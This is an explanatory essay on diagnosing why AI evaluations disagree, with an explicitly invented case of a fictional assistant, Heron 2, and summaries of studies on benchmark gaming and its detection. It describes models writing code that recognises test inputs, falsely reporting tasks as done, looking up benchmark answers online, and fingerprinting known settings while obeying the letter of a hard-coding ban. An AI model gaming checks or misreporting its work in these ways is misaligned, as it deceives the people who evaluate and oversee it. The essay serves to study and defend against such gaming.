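Anthropic's investigation of a compiler bug in 2025 shows how changing one thing can help narrow down a cause. Its engineers reduced the fault to a short piece of code that gave wrong results on a TPU. Anthropic reports that the same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor, which ruled out the code itself.

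A check for gaming can also hinder honest research. Hamin and Edelman report that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and that blocking Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15%. Some of that drop might come from the lost research, and developers could estimate how much by blocking the site during similar tasks whose answers aren't on it.

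Several explanations can be true at once, as they were for Claude Code. An investigator who finds one cause should therefore check whether it is large enough to explain the whole gap.

### A verdict on Heron 2

The method can settle the harder version of the decision about Heron 2, the fictional assistant. In that version, the coding score and the A/B test favoured the new model, but three of the twelve reviewers reported that it falsely claimed to have finished work. All the results below are also invented.

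The benchmark team and the reviewers had used the same snapshot, so the investigators first test whether noise explains the disagreement. They give both models the same 200 new tasks from employees' work, and people who don't know which model did which task check the results. Heron 2 falsely claims to have completed 18 tasks, and Heron 1 falsely claims to have completed 5. If the models were equally honest, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time. A change in the mix of users can't explain it either, because both models had the same tasks.

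Next they look for a bug. The false claims are spread evenly across the servers and are as common in the benchmark's harness as in the product, so a fault on particular servers or a difference between harnesses is unlikely to be the cause. Both models score about three points lower on newly written coding tasks, so contamination doesn't explain Heron 2's lead.

The benchmark lets agents see the tests while they work. When the investigators hide the tests, Heron 1 falls from 64% to 63% and Heron 2 from 71% to 66%. An honest agent may also do slightly worse without the tests, and Heron 1's one-point loss is a rough estimate of that effect. The other four points that Heron 2 loses are probably due to gaming, because the transcripts show that it often writes code that recognises a test's inputs and returns the expected outputs, then reports that the task is done. Its real gain over Heron 1 is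 about three points, which a benchmark of 2,000 tasks is large enough to measure.

Removing the cues that reveal a test doesn't change the rate of false claims, so evaluation awareness is probably not the cause of the disagreement. The remaining possible cause is the A/B test. Its ratings accurately measured first impressions, because users rated most answers within a minute, but many users who had received a false claim reopened the task later that week.

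The reviewers were right, and the benchmark overstated a real improvement. The developer should hold Heron 2, retrain it using hidden tests, and make release depend on its rate of false claims. A majority vote would have released the model, and a veto would have stopped it without showing the developer what to fix.

### How well evaluators can detect gaming

Heron 2's investigators relied on transcripts and hidden tests, and researchers have measured how well such methods work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents problems from LiveCodeBench and made it easy to cheat by editing the test files or writing the expected answers into the code. It checked three ways of catching this against human review: hidden tests, a language model as judge, and a detector for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added very little.

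That result may not carry over to larger tasks. Zhong and colleagues' judges also did well on LiveCodeBench but missed far more cheating on SWE-bench, where there is more code to read and the models' justifications are more plausible.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues stress-tested benchmarks themselves in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*. They trained models on either a benchmark's training questions or its test questions. The results were almost the same, although training on the test questions should give a large advantage. They conclude that such benchmarks can't reliably distinguish further progress. When they changed the type or difficulty of the questions, or used counterfactual scenarios, models trained by existing methods struggled despite their high benchmark scores. Some of the changed questions may have been harder, so a lower score doesn't always mean the original score was misleading.

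In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) studied what happens when a search repeatedly selects for a score. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote programs for a graphics chip, and nobody told them to game the score. In each round, a model proposed a new version, and the software kept it only if it scored better than the current version on a few known settings, such as particular input sizes. Gallego then ran the final version on a setting that the search had not used.

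The winner improved by at least 5% on the known settings in 53 searches, but in 16 of them (30%) the improvement didn't carry over. Gallego read the code to find out why:

- Nine programs were specially tuned for the known settings, which he calls fingerprinting.
- Two gave wrong results on the held-out setting.
- Three used a strategy that suited only the kind of data in the known settings.
- Two were sound, but the hardware had no speed left to gain on the held-out setting.

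In one case, Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for what it called "the benchmark case". The program ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the known settings, but only 0.90 times as fast on the held-out one. The instructions had forbidden hard-coding a setting's value. Opus 4.7 complied by having the program read the value at run time and take the fast path if it matched the benchmark's.

A simple text search finds code that checks for particular settings, so Gallego recommends it as a first filter. But it would have missed one of the worst slowdowns, to 0.34 times the original speed, because that program contained no such check. Running the programs on the held-out setting exposed the slowdown. Held-out tests may have been more useful here than in *EvilGenie* because they measured speed as well as correctness, and most of the specially tuned programs still gave correct answers.

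Gallego also calculates how many test cases would guarantee an honest score. If each round reveals only which of two versions is better, *k* rounds leak *k* bits of information about the test. With 95% confidence, a score between 0 and 1 then overstates the true value by at most

*r* = √(((*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln 20) / (2*N*)),

where *N* is the number of independent test cases. With ten rounds and three cases, *r* is 1.33, which is larger than the whole scale and so guarantees nothing. Reducing *r* to 0.1 takes about 530 cases. The formula covers the worst case, and an ordinary search would usually inflate the score by less. Still, a developer that makes ten training decisions by looking at the same small benchmark has a similar problem.

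The 30% figure is rough. Gallego used one type of chip and ran each combination of model and task once, for 10 to 15 rounds. When he repeated three of the searches, one of the improvements didn't recur. Programs like these are also unusually easy to specialise, so the rate could be quite different for chat or office work.

### Benchmarks for developers who train to the test

Evaluators can also try to remove the incentive for gaming. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model this as a game between an evaluator that knows only some of the important tasks and a developer that wants the highest score. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to improve at anything else. If the evaluator instead draws tasks at random from a private list, the developer does best by preparing for everything that might be on it, which could include abilities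 the evaluator has never thought of testing.

This protection wears off as the developer sees more tasks. In the model, an upper limit on the harm grows in proportion to

*kt* / (*kt* + *F*),

where *k* is the number of tasks revealed in each round, *t* the number of rounds and *F* the number of tasks that matter. With 400 such tasks and 8 revealed each time, the fraction is 17% after 10 rounds and 50% after 50. Revealing one task at a time would keep it at 11% after 50 rounds, but a score based on one task is very noisy. The remedy is to keep adding tasks where the benchmark has gaps, for example after users report failures that it didn't predict.

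Truong and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on the results of 48 AI models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The simulated evaluator knew about only four of eight underlying skills. Without new tasks, the harm grew over 200 rounds, but with regular corrections it rose and then fell. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated rarely, which they say is the default for many benchmarks.

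No real developers took part in the simulation, and the theory depends on what developers believe will be tested, which is hard to measure. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to audit. Keeping tests up to date may be the bigger obstacle, since HELM, a well-known public benchmark collection, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proposes a defence that works even when the metric is public. The paper studies recommendation systems, where a platform could lower its measured harm by replacing a harmful post with a paraphrase that the detector scores as safer. The defence gives every version of a post the highest score that any version receives. In one example, a platform passes if its average score is at most 0.20. Each harmful post has a version that scores at least 0.85, but a paraphrase can score as low as 0.10.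 With the defence, at most 0.20 / 0.85, or 23.5%, of what a passing platform shows can be harmful. Without it, the same calculation gives 0.20 / 0.10, or 200%, so passing places no limit on the share of harmful posts.

AI developers could do the same with harmful requests by treating ten paraphrases as one test and recording the worst answer. Burnat and Davidson tested their metric only on synthetic data. The guarantee depends on grouping the versions correctly and doesn't cover versions that nobody included.

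### Why agreement doesn't rule out gaming

Three of Gallego's task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out setting. In one program, Gemini wrote a special code path for exactly that setting, and the program ran 15.7 times as fast as the original in the final test. The known and held-out results agreed only because Gemini had used the description. Counting only the failures therefore understates how common fingerprinting was.

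Gallego repeated the searches for those three tasks with and without the revealing details. Removing the details eliminated all four special paths they had prompted. The overall pass rate hardly changed, but one of GPT-5.5's programs fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times the original speed on the held-out setting. Secrecy didn't always help, because a model can predict a standard setting from public knowledge. Gallego recommends held-out tests that a model can't predict from a short list, such as an unusual distribution of data.

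A second good result should reassure an evaluator less if a model with a gamed first score would be likely to produce it too. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model's high score was gamed. If models with genuine scores pass a held-out test 95% of the time and models with gamed scores pass 30% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of gaming to about 7%. If the test has leaked and models with gamed scores also pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves the chance at 20%.
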